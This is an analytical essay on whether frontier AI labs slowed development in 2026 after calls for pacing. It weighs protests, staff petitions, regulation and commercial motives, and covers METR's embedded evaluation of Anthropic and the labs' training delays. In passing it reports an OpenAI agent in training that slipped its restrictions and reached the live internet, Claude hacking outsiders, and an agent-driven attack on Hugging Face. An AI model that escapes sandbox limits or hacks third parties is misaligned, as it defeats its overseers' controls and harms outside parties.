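Infobae, an Argentine news site, observed that the only step Anthropic would take alone was to let outside evaluators monitor it. They would have desks in its offices and could publish unfavourable findings. But Anthropic could admit them and keep training at full speed, and Amodei made any slowdown depend on other labs and governments.

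Amodei also warned that if the democracies gave up more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would overtake them. He hoped for an extra year or two to make AI safer. If the lead were only the four months or so that Mozilla estimated for open-weight models, American labs could safely take that long only if the lead grew, which Amodei wanted to achieve partly through controls on chip exports, or if China slowed down too.

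The other leaders replied the same day, Musk after an hour, Altman after two and a half and Hassabis after nine (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

| Lab | What its leader said | What it offered to do alone | What it required before slowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" | Admit embedded evaluators | Agreement among labs, with help from governments |
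| SpaceXAI | "Dario is right" | Nothing | Musk did not say |
| OpenAI | "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" | Admit embedded evaluators | Altman did not say |
| Google DeepMind | The essay "points towards the right path forward" | Nothing | Hassabis said the details needed work |

Altman went a little further on 13 September. In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, he said that OpenAI could start work on shared safety standards without waiting for new laws or an exemption from competition law. None of the four gave a date, a maximum speed or a test for when to slow down. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting model training, so even he had not promised what the marchers wanted.

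### How much can the marches explain?

Campaigners can point out that they asked for a conditional pause in September 2025, before Hassabis said in January that he was open to one and Anthropic wrote much the same in June. Journalists were also more likely to ask executives about a joint pause once protesters had made it an issue. PauseAI's account of its strategy, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, argues that one reason nobody tries to stop the race is the belief that it can't be stopped. If the race is an assurance game, in which each lab would slow down if it expected the others to, campaigners could help just by changing that belief.

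But the idea of slowing down together didn't come only from the campaigners. Their own page cited a clause in OpenAI's charter, in which the company promised to stop competing with another lab that was closer to AGI. Even without a march, executives had an obvious reason to prefer a conditional promise to an unconditional one. The similar wording used by campaigners and executives may show that campaigners chose a demand the labs were already close to accepting.

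The timing gives little support to the idea that campaigning changed the labs' position. Stop the AI Race had made roughly the same demand since September 2025, but most of the labs' shift came between June and September 2026. The marches grew in that time, but only from dozens of people to a few hundred, while the technology and the political climate changed a great deal that summer.

Small marches came before a large shift, but that does not show that they caused it. If the summer's other events already had a 90% chance of leading the four executives to say what they did, the marches could have raised that chance by at most ten percentage points. Nobody knows what the chance was without the marches, and the organisers' claims do not help to estimate it.

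The executives' silence about protesters is also weak evidence that the protests had no effect, because a chief executive who had given in to a hunger striker would probably still prefer to talk about technical evidence. Financial Express reported in July that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had responded directly to the marchers' demand.

Stop the AI Race marched again on 17 September, after the executives had endorsed pacing, and asked San Francisco's mayor and supervisors to declare an AI emergency. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reported dozens of protesters, and Torrez's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026) counted about two dozen. The low turnout is poor evidence that support had fallen, because Trazzi had announced the march less than two days earlier and it took place on a Thursday morning,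 whereas the March and July marches were on Saturdays. It does show that the street protests were much smaller than the online audience for Coxon's posts.

### Did staff change their leaders' minds?

Staff opinion fits the pattern across companies better. Mowshowitz quotes a count from the evening the petition launched, when 9.8% of employees at Anthropic had signed, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. He noted that SpaceX, which now owned xAI, was conspicuously missing. In September Anthropic and OpenAI offered to admit evaluators, while Hassabis and Musk offered only general support.

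The pattern covers only four companies, though, and it could arise without any pressure from staff. Anthropic tends to hire people who worry about AI risk, and its leaders share that worry. Employees may also have signed because their leaders had. Amodei signed the petition himself, so he can't simply have been yielding to it. Musk's company had few or no signatories, so pressure from its staff is unlikely to explain why he agreed with Amodei.

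Some employees apparently still felt that signing was risky. A launch-day copy of the signatures lists 867 named and 267 anonymous employees, so almost a quarter hid their names despite the company endorsements (akrolsmir, 2026, in *Pacing the Frontier*).

Coxon's resignation probably affected the timing. Amodei published his essay within four days of it, while the public and Congress were paying attention. Infobae found that the essay repeated Coxon's diagnosis point by point without naming him. But the resignation can hardly have caused the labs' change of direction, because Anthropic's statement, the petition and OpenAI's August announcement all came earlier. Altman said on 12 September that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks", which suggests that the discussions began before Coxon left.

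### The reasons the executives gave

Amodei said two things had convinced him. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the start of the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack, which worried him because he thought more capable agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

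Anthropic made its June statement almost seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so the attack cannot explain the statement, but faster progress can. The attack fits Altman's change of tone better. He had been a leading advocate of faster AI development, but he now had to explain a failure at his own company. OpenAI paused training soon afterwards. The most recent protest it had faced in San Francisco was the July march, but its own models' behaviour was the more urgent problem.

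The attack also changed the minds of people outside the labs. Mowshowitz wrote that before the attack he would have opposed forcing labs to slow down for its own sake, but that OpenAI might now have to stop and fix severe problems. Coxon thought the attack had made agreements between American labs "more viable", according to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*. Critics, employees and executives all changed their views after the attack, so it is a more likely cause than a campaign that had been running for months.

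Even so, the attack and public pressure overlap as explanations. Without the attack, fewer employees might have signed the petition, and Coxon's warning might have sounded less believable. Public attention also made the attack harder for the labs to dismiss. OpenAI might have fixed the flaw and moved on if journalists, staff and campaigners had not been ready to treat the attack as a warning.

### Fear of regulation

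Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms it had not chosen. Amodei's essay appeared less than eight weeks before the midterm elections, when members of Congress were asking the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Labs that expected some form of regulation had good reason to propose a milder version.

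Three days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. His call is consistent with OpenAI hoping to shape the rules, but also with it sincerely wanting better safety.

David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, he said, the public would know that they had wanted rules to protect their own position or to influence the election. His test is too simple, because a lab might sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first, for the reasons given in the two-lab example. But he was right that labs reveal more by giving something up than by asking for rules.

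Amodei published his second essay on pacing in late November, after the election. According to Mowshowitz, he listed five elements he thought any AI law should include at minimum. The timing is some evidence against the idea that the September essay was only an election tactic. It is weaker evidence against fear of regulation as a motive, since Congress could still act after the election.

If the labs did come round because they feared regulation, outsiders still deserve some of the credit, because politicians were responding to voters' worries about AI. The pressure would have reached the labs through Congress, and the people who alarmed voters would have mattered more than those who marched past the labs' offices.

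### Commercial interest before a flotation

Quartz pointed out that Anthropic sent regulators a confidential draft of its prospectus in the same week as its June statement. Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. A slowdown that keeps every lab in its current position benefits the leader. Karpf added in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was very concerned about AI, but not enough to delay taking Anthropic public.

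Von Thun's point that the labs could gain from rules that hold back their competitors applies here too. The American Conservative called the likely result a cartel, since new companies might not be able to afford to comply.

Commercial interest explains the careful wording well. In June and September Anthropic could present itself to investors and recruits as responsible without giving up growth, because the conditions for a slowdown had not been met. Commercial interest explains other labs' replies less well, because Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI had less reason than Anthropic to preserve the existing order, although they might have welcomed a slower leader. Musk also had a business reason to stay friendly with Amodei, since Anthropic was a major customer of his data centres, as International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* noted.

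Investors might also have punished a lab they expected to slow down. Anthropic's high valuation depended on rapid growth, so Amodei took some risk by calling for limits two months before the company listed. The risk was modest, though, because he made the limits conditional.

OpenAI appeared to make a larger sacrifice by delaying its plans to go public, but the delay is weak evidence that it gave up money for safety. On 12 September Altman ruled out a listing that year, saying that OpenAI had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), however, OpenAI's finance chief had favoured a 2027 listing since at least the previous year, while Altman had wanted to move sooner. By June the company was already leaning towards 2027. Safety may still have settled the disagreement over timing.

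A final commercial explanation is that the leading labs were well ahead of everyone else. Alberto, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI and Anthropic had a large enough lead to slow down without handing it to China. Coxon had also prepared the public for the message, and the hacks had made the danger credible. If Alberto was right, Amodei may have believed in the risks for years and spoken up when a slowdown no longer threatened his company's position.

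### What evidence would separate the explanations?

Dated drafts of Amodei's essay and the minutes of board meetings would be the most useful evidence. If Anthropic had settled on the plan before 8 September, Coxon could have affected only the date it appeared. If staff had threatened to leave unless the company acted, there should be messages about it from July or August. A memo about the marches would support the campaigners' claims much better than the order of events does. None of these documents is public.

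The labs' later behaviour can also help, because the explanations lead to different predictions:

- If the danger itself changed the leaders' minds, they should keep supporting a slowdown after public attention fades, and support it more strongly after a new incident.
- If staff opinion was decisive, the labs with the most worried employees should make the firmest commitments, and those commitments should weaken if the employees leave.
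- If the labs mainly feared regulation, they should lose interest when Congress does, and oppose rules stricter than their own proposals.
- If commercial interest was the main reason, labs should favour pacing when they are ahead and resist it when they are behind.
- If protest mattered, labs that campaigners targeted should have moved sooner or further than similar labs that they left alone.

The last prediction is hard to test, because campaigners marched on nearly all the leading labs within a few months. If they had marched on a random half, researchers could have compared the two groups, although the labs watch each other so closely that the marches could also have influenced the other half.

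On current evidence, faster progress and the Hugging Face attack best explain the shift. They fit its timing, the executives cited them, and they persuaded people who had nothing to gain. Staff opinion and fear of regulation probably affected how soon the leaders spoke and how far they went, while commercial interest helps explain why they attached so many conditions. The marches may have made a joint pause easier to discuss, but nobody has shown that any executive changed position because of them.

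## Have the labs slowed down since they said they should?

When Amodei asked the industry to slow down in September 2026, his company, Anthropic, was improving its models about twice as fast as it had a year earlier. METR reached that estimate after working with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic has since delayed a large training run, and OpenAI halted some of its training after a security failure. Both labs and Google kept releasing models.

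### METR's study of Anthropic

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from using AI in the research, and what might stop it. Anthropic handed over most of the data that METR requested. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of what it received, which included:

- test scores for unreleased models;
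- figures on training compute (the computing power that goes into making a model) and on how efficiently Anthropic used it;
- staff numbers, and which people had contributed which advances;
- the amount of code that staff produced and the company's spending on AI agents;
- internal surveys, and documents about research that AI had done on its own;
- about 15 interviews with key staff, which left out the most sensitive topics.

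METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Since October 2025, that number had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After weighing other evidence, METR estimated that the pace had roughly doubled, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani mention some disagreement within METR's team.

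Anthropic reported an acceleration of 1.7 times when it released a smaller model, Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Its best guess, which it called very uncertain, was that about 80% came from Anthropic's use of AI. On that estimate, a lab whose pace doubled from 1 to 2 would have reached only 1.2 without AI. People still directed the research and mostly used AI as an assistant. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them around 12 times as productive, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Someone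 who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

The index may exaggerate progress because it covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the latest year look faster by comparison. METR found no shortage of data, compute or ideas that seemed likely to stop the acceleration within a year, but it changed its mind about this several times during the study.

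Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic cut material from the public version, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks and the detailed list of data that METR had seen. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reproduces a reply posted on the day of publication by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, though he said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

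McCandlish's argument is reasonable, but the cuts also protect Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell which purpose a given cut served. Anthropic had also been more cautious in its own publications, saying in an August report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research (Benzinga, 2026). METR read the public and private versions of that report and judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

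The study can't show whether Anthropic slowed down after Amodei's first essay. METR compared the year to October 2026 with earlier years, and only about the last seven weeks of that year came after the essay.

### What the labs released

The launches continued through the autumn. Those since the start of September include:

| Lab | Models and release dates |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September), Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September), Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9 November) |
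| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra (from 3 September), another model on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol (29 September) |
| Google | Four Gemini 4 models from mid-October, ending with Gemini 4 Neon (18 November) |

Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Google launches within about five weeks. Hassabis had endorsed the direction of Amodei's essay, but in the same month Google's Logan Kilpatrick said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement".

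These release dates are weak evidence of how fast the labs were training models after 12 September. A model on sale in late September had probably finished its main training weeks or months earlier, so a lab that slowed its training that month could still have launched finished models. A slowdown in training would show up in release dates in 2027.

The labs could still have withheld finished models, as Anthropic did with Mythos from February to June that year. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an essay by a software developer, Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. The autumn launches show that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI took slowing down to mean a general halt to releases.

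### Anthropic's delay and the 14-day wait

On 30 November, in his second essay on pacing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of its next big training run from November to January. The delay, of at least six weeks, affects pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Amodei promised to extend the delay if he was not satisfied with the company's progress on safety and security by January.

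Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. By his account, Anthropic wanted to make the new model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) harder to steal and to make the model more reliably behave as its developers intend. He said the purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

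Anthropic had also already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company says it had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that it also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its own use of another while testing continued.

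Amodei acknowledged in a note to the essay that smaller research projects were continuing and would make up for part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). If researchers find a better training method in December, the January run may produce a stronger model than the November run would have. The delay will then have set Anthropic back by less than six weeks.

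Amodei nevertheless called six weeks substantial, because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead.

Anthropic's other new restraint is to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Work on safety, security and alignment (getting models to behave as intended) is exempt. Amodei described the rule as an experiment that gives people time to study a model before using it to help build the next one.

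How much the rule slows research depends on how much each new model speeds it up. Suppose Anthropic trains a better model every six weeks, and each one makes research 10% faster. Researchers would then spend two of every six weeks using the previous model, and lose about 3% of their speed. If each new model doubled the speed of research, they would lose about 17%. The rule would therefore slow research much more if AI came to do most of it, which is the situation Amodei fears.

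### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI first paused some of its training before the labs' leaders called for a slowdown. After the attack on Hugging Face, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

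The second pause was broader. On 20 September an AI agent in training found a gap in its restrictions and reached the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run, and on 25 September it announced that it was pausing all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions*, the company said its case for safety had assumed the model could not get online. OpenAI gave no date for resuming, but the pause would last until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and made further attempts to break the system's defences.

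Four days after OpenAI paused work on its most capable models, it released a new model, as Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026) pointed out. The two decisions are consistent, since OpenAI hadn't promised to stop selling its other models, but customers would hardly have noticed the pause.

OpenAI's pauses show that it will interrupt its most valuable work when it finds a serious problem, which is more than many critics expected. They are weaker evidence of pacing, because OpenAI promised to resume once it had fixed the problem, however fast its rivals or its own models were advancing. Anthropic's delay comes closer to pacing, since Anthropic says nothing had gone wrong.

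### The critics' case and the best reply

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the January run begin, which is Tech Trenches' main objection to the delay. Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The 14-day wait has the same weakness, because the company decides for itself what counts as safety research and what counts as capabilities research. Amodei himself wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

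The delay was also already public by the end of November. Anthropic had told investors in its prospectus of 26 October that it had recently put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect the weights. The prospectus included the delay among the risks to the business and warned that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic presented the delay as a risk before the listing and as leadership afterwards.

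But the prospectus is also the best evidence that the delay is real. Companies can face legal action over false statements to investors, so even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something. The prospectus does not establish the reason for the delay. Anthropic might have needed the extra weeks anyway, perhaps to finish its secure computing clusters, and then described an engineering delay as a safety measure. Moving more than 100 people off other work makes that less likely, though outsiders can't check those moves either.

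Tech Trenches also complains that Anthropic keeps issuing warnings close to a product launch or a fundraising event. That is true, but it would be hard for the company to avoid. Between September and November, Anthropic released models on three dates, published its prospectus on a fourth and listed its shares on a fifth. About seven-eighths of the days in those three months fell within 11 days of at least one of these events. Both of Amodei's essays came out within that range, but so would most essays published on random days in the same period.

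Investors did not seem to think the delay would hurt Anthropic much, though the share price is weak evidence of how they reacted to Amodei's essay. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day he announced the delay, but the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced the funds that track them to buy. Investors who had read the prospectus also already knew about the delay.

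### What could outsiders check?

A lab could promise to slow down in several ways, and some are much easier to check than others.

| What the lab promises | What outsiders can see | What an evaluator inside could check | How the lab could comply and still advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later releases | Launch dates | Whether finished models are waiting | Use new models internally |
| A later training start | Only what the lab announces | Dated plans and logs from the computing clusters | Run smaller experiments meanwhile |
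| Less computing power | Large data centres, but not what runs in them | Records of each training run | Find more efficient methods |
| Slower research | Test scores of released models | Test scores of unreleased models | Improve abilities that the tests miss |

Governments could monitor computing power by counting data centres, but METR's study suggests that this would not be enough. An inspector who measured only Anthropic's training compute would have missed that the company's pace had doubled.

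The speed of research is harder to measure directly. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* estimates trends from public models, in one version counting only those that beat every earlier model on release. This method can't detect progress that a lab hasn't made public. According to Mowshowitz, one could argue from Anthropic's public models alone that the rate of progress had not changed apart from one jump, but the unreleased models made that argument untenable.

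Even full access to test scores might not reveal a short slowdown. If Anthropic had made no progress for six weeks of the past year, its pace over that year would have been about 1.7 times the old rate instead of 1.9. Both figures lie well within METR's confidence interval, so an evaluator would have to look at dated plans and computing logs to confirm the delay.

Congress could also demand information that Anthropic withheld from the public. The writer Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena the company. Mowshowitz supports the idea and also wants members to read METR's full report. Legislators could then judge the evidence without publishing details that might help other labs go faster.

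### Evaluators inside the labs

The first trial of an embedded evaluator was small. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors its AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two groups couldn't question the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

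In a larger arrangement announced on October 15, Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and about the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require cuts within narrow, agreed categories. METR can publicly object to a cut without revealing the removed material, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

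These terms are better than those METR had for its November study, when Anthropic could cut any non-public information. McCandlish described that study as separate from the new arrangement. Still, Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* notes that Anthropic regards details of its training and computing power as trade secrets. Those details would show when a training run started and how large it was. METR might therefore be able to see whether Anthropic had kept its promise and publish a yes or no, but have little freedom to publish the proof.

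Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's permission to publish. A middle tier of evaluators will receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and talking to Hugging Face.

The labs choose their own evaluators, which gives an evaluator a reason not to offend them. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but it says companies have given it access to their models and free tokens for using them. A lab that disliked its findings could withdraw both. Reuters reported, in an article carried by NDTV, that Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, though Anthropic later became more flexible.

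OpenAI has promised evaluators similar access. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have signed a White House agreement on independent evaluation, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Signing does not mean that a lab has admitted evaluators, who are known to have worked on site only at Anthropic and OpenAI. The six-day investigation at OpenAI was much narrower than METR's continuing presence at Anthropic.

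The evaluators' published work covers how well Anthropic monitored its agents, what OpenAI's agents did during the attack, and how fast Anthropic was advancing. None of it tested whether a lab had kept a promise to slow down. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators could eventually check this. They recommend that evaluators work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months. On that schedule, METR's team at Anthropic would report by mid-January, around the time the delayed training run is due to begin.

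### How far three months of evidence goes

Anthropic has probably delayed one training run by more than a month, and OpenAI has interrupted its training at least twice. These changes at individual labs don't show that the frontier as a whole is advancing more slowly, and Google's four launches are some reason to doubt that it is.

It is too early to conclude that the promises were empty, because even a sincere slowdown across the industry would barely be visible yet. METR stopped collecting data on 29 October, a month before Amodei announced the delay, and the models released this autumn mostly reflect decisions the labs made before September.

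January will be a better test of Anthropic. If it starts the run on time and METR confirms that the security work is finished, the delay will look like a real but limited sacrifice. If it extends the delay while Google and OpenAI keep training, it will have continued to slow down without its rivals, which none of the four leaders offered to do in September.

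## What happens when pressure reaches some competitors and not others?

Campaigners can hurt some AI labs much more than others, and the labs they can hurt most are not always the ones taking the greatest risks. In the two-lab example, a penalty on one lab alone made that lab hold back and gave its rival the lead. The same could happen between American companies, or between American and Chinese ones.

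### Which labs are most exposed?

Anthropic depends more than its rivals on a reputation for being careful, and it often makes some concessions when critics attack that reputation, but the concessions described here did not slow it down. In summer 2026, AI researchers discovered that the company had secretly limited how its Fable 5 model could help with their work. Anthropic kept the limits but made them visible, according to The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep*. It also walked back a letter to Congress that had blamed "misconfiguration" for incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. That autumn the press obtained a bill that Anthropic had drafted for Congress, which would have overridden parts of state AI law. After critics objected, the company's head of federal affairs said it would revise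 the wording, but Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* still considered this inadequate.

OpenAI has far more consumers who could boycott it, but the QuitGPT campaign cost it a tiny share of its revenue even by the organisers' estimate. OpenAI's staff and the two attorneys general who supervise its nonprofit parent have more influence than its consumers do.

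Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so people who cancel a chatbot subscription barely affect them. Their founders also hold most of the shareholder votes. Thousands of Google employees acted together to force the company out of Project Maven in 2018, but most who object now do so individually. Mowshowitz reports in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that Robert O'Callahan, for example, resigned from a Google DeepMind team designing faster AI chips because he thought AI was already advancing too fast.

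Musk controls xAI and has promoted Grok as less restricted than other chatbots, so critics who call it reckless may help advertise it. Western campaigners have even less influence over Chinese developers, because few of their staff are likely to apply to American labs and American voters have no say in who regulates them.

Open release weakens pressure on any developer, because nobody can recall copies of a model already downloaded. Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, argues that a law can't let anyone publish any open-weight model and also prevent catastrophic misuse. Campaigners who wanted to restrict such models would face opposition from most of the industry. In July 2026 hundreds of companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed a letter in favour of a permissive policy. Anthropic refused to sign, citing public safety, though The American Conservative suspects that Anthropic mainly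 wanted to hold back cheaper competitors.

| Developer | Who has leverage | What protects it | What happened under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Recruits, staff and safety-minded critics | Founders' voting control | It promised to revise its draft bill |
| OpenAI | Staff, consumers and two attorneys general | ChatGPT's popularity | It kept nonprofit control and reopened its Pentagon deal |
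| Google | Staff and regulators | Advertising revenue and founders' votes | It left Maven in 2018 but overruled staff in 2026 |
| Meta | Regulators | Advertising revenue and its founder's votes | It weakened its promise to pause despite poor safety grades |
| xAI | Governments that can block Grok | Musk's control | It restricted image editing, but incompletely |
| Chinese developers | Mainly their own government | Distance and open releases | DeepSeek and Alibaba ignored a safety questionnaire |

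### The MisAnthropic statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, an attack on the company that many people considered the most careful. The statement says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". It accuses Anthropic of using its safety image to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving rules. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and urges people to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power".

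Anthropic's own documents support much of this. The company had dropped its promise to pause alone, and its prospectus described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, as Mint reported. The charge about lobbying is more disputed. The organisers said that Anthropic had tried to weaken safety bills in California and New York, while Amodei counts its support for SB 53, a California safety law, among the choices that hurt the company in some way.

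The signers had little else in common. Nate Soares wants to stop superintelligence altogether. Guillaume Verdon founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, so he presumably objects to Anthropic's power more than to its speed. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, whose business relies on the open models that Anthropic wants to regulate. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, said the signers "disagree on almost everything".

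Critics who study AI's present harms object instead to Anthropic's priorities. Heidy Khlaaf, quoted in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, said that the company had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on ordinary errors and misuse.

Such a broad coalition was hard to dismiss as a single faction, but its members would have struggled to agree on a demand. The egg campaigners had asked each company for one specific change by a set date, whereas the MisAnthropic signers did not ask Anthropic for any particular concession.

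Anthropic did not immediately respond, according to *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (The National, 2026). In September, after Coxon resigned, the company had defended itself by claiming "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" (City AM, *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*). Twelve days after the statement, Amodei answered part of the charge in his second pacing essay, without presenting it as a reply. He wrote that the race to the top does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead.

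In an exchange with Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, Amodei had already cited the delay to Mythos, strict filters on biological questions and the dispute with the Pentagon as examples of Anthropic's sacrifices. Calvin's evidence that Anthropic was racing included $500 billion in computing deals, an in-house chip team and the dropped promise. Mowshowitz accepted that Anthropic's sacrifices had hurt the company, but thought that circumstances had forced some of them.

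The statement had at least 80 prominent signatories at first and more than 1,000 by 24 November (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). It had no visible effect on the flotation, and the shares ended their first day about 17% higher. Investors had probably placed most of their orders before the statement came out, so this was a poor test of whether it could change their minds. The statement also cannot explain the training delay that Amodei announced on 30 November, because the October prospectus had already mentioned the delay.

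### Should campaigners press the most responsive lab?

People often ask the pause campaigner Holly Elmore why she attacks Anthropic when other AI companies are worse. She replies in *Anthropic delenda est* that Anthropic does the same harm as the others and also spreads the idea that someone can build superintelligence safely. If that idea helps every lab recruit staff and reassure politicians, discrediting Anthropic would weaken them all.

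Labs also copy each other. Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, and OpenAI made the same promise within hours. Pressure on OpenAI has changed Anthropic's behavior too. According to *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a forum discussion of criticisms of Anthropic, the company had used secret non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and backed off only after critics attacked OpenAI for a similar practice.

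Another reason, according to Karpf, is that Anthropic is not struggling or an underdog. It had reported two profitable quarters in a row and was telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market. If it is setting the pace, slowing it could do more than slowing a company already behind.

The main argument against targeting Anthropic is that its rivals might gain its customers and staff. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, for example, OpenAI had its own Pentagon contract within hours. *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a 2023 debate about pausing AI, warns that the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey a pause, so a poorly enforced pause would hurt them for no gain.

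If pressure on one lab sent its customers to a rival, the loss of safety would depend on which rival they chose. In the Future of Life Institute's July grades, OpenAI was not far behind Anthropic, while xAI failed. The grades are too crude to settle the matter, but they suggest that a customer who left Anthropic would be choosing a slightly less careful lab in OpenAI and a much less careful one in xAI.

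Attacks on broken promises could also discourage labs from making promises. Suppose a lab gains 2 units of goodwill by making a promise and loses 5 by breaking it. If the lab sees a 50% chance of having to break the promise, it expects a net loss of 0.5, so it does better to promise nothing. But if campaigners also criticised labs that refused to promise, and refusing lost a lab 1 unit, promising would again be the better choice. Campaigners therefore have good reason to criticise xAI for promising little as well as Anthropic for retreating.

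The most responsive lab is a sensible target when the goal is a practice that other labs can adopt with little sacrifice, such as admitting evaluators. A slowdown is different because rivals gain by not copying it. Even with evaluators, only one of the three other labs whose leaders had endorsed Anthropic's plan quickly matched its promise to admit them.

### China as the hardest case

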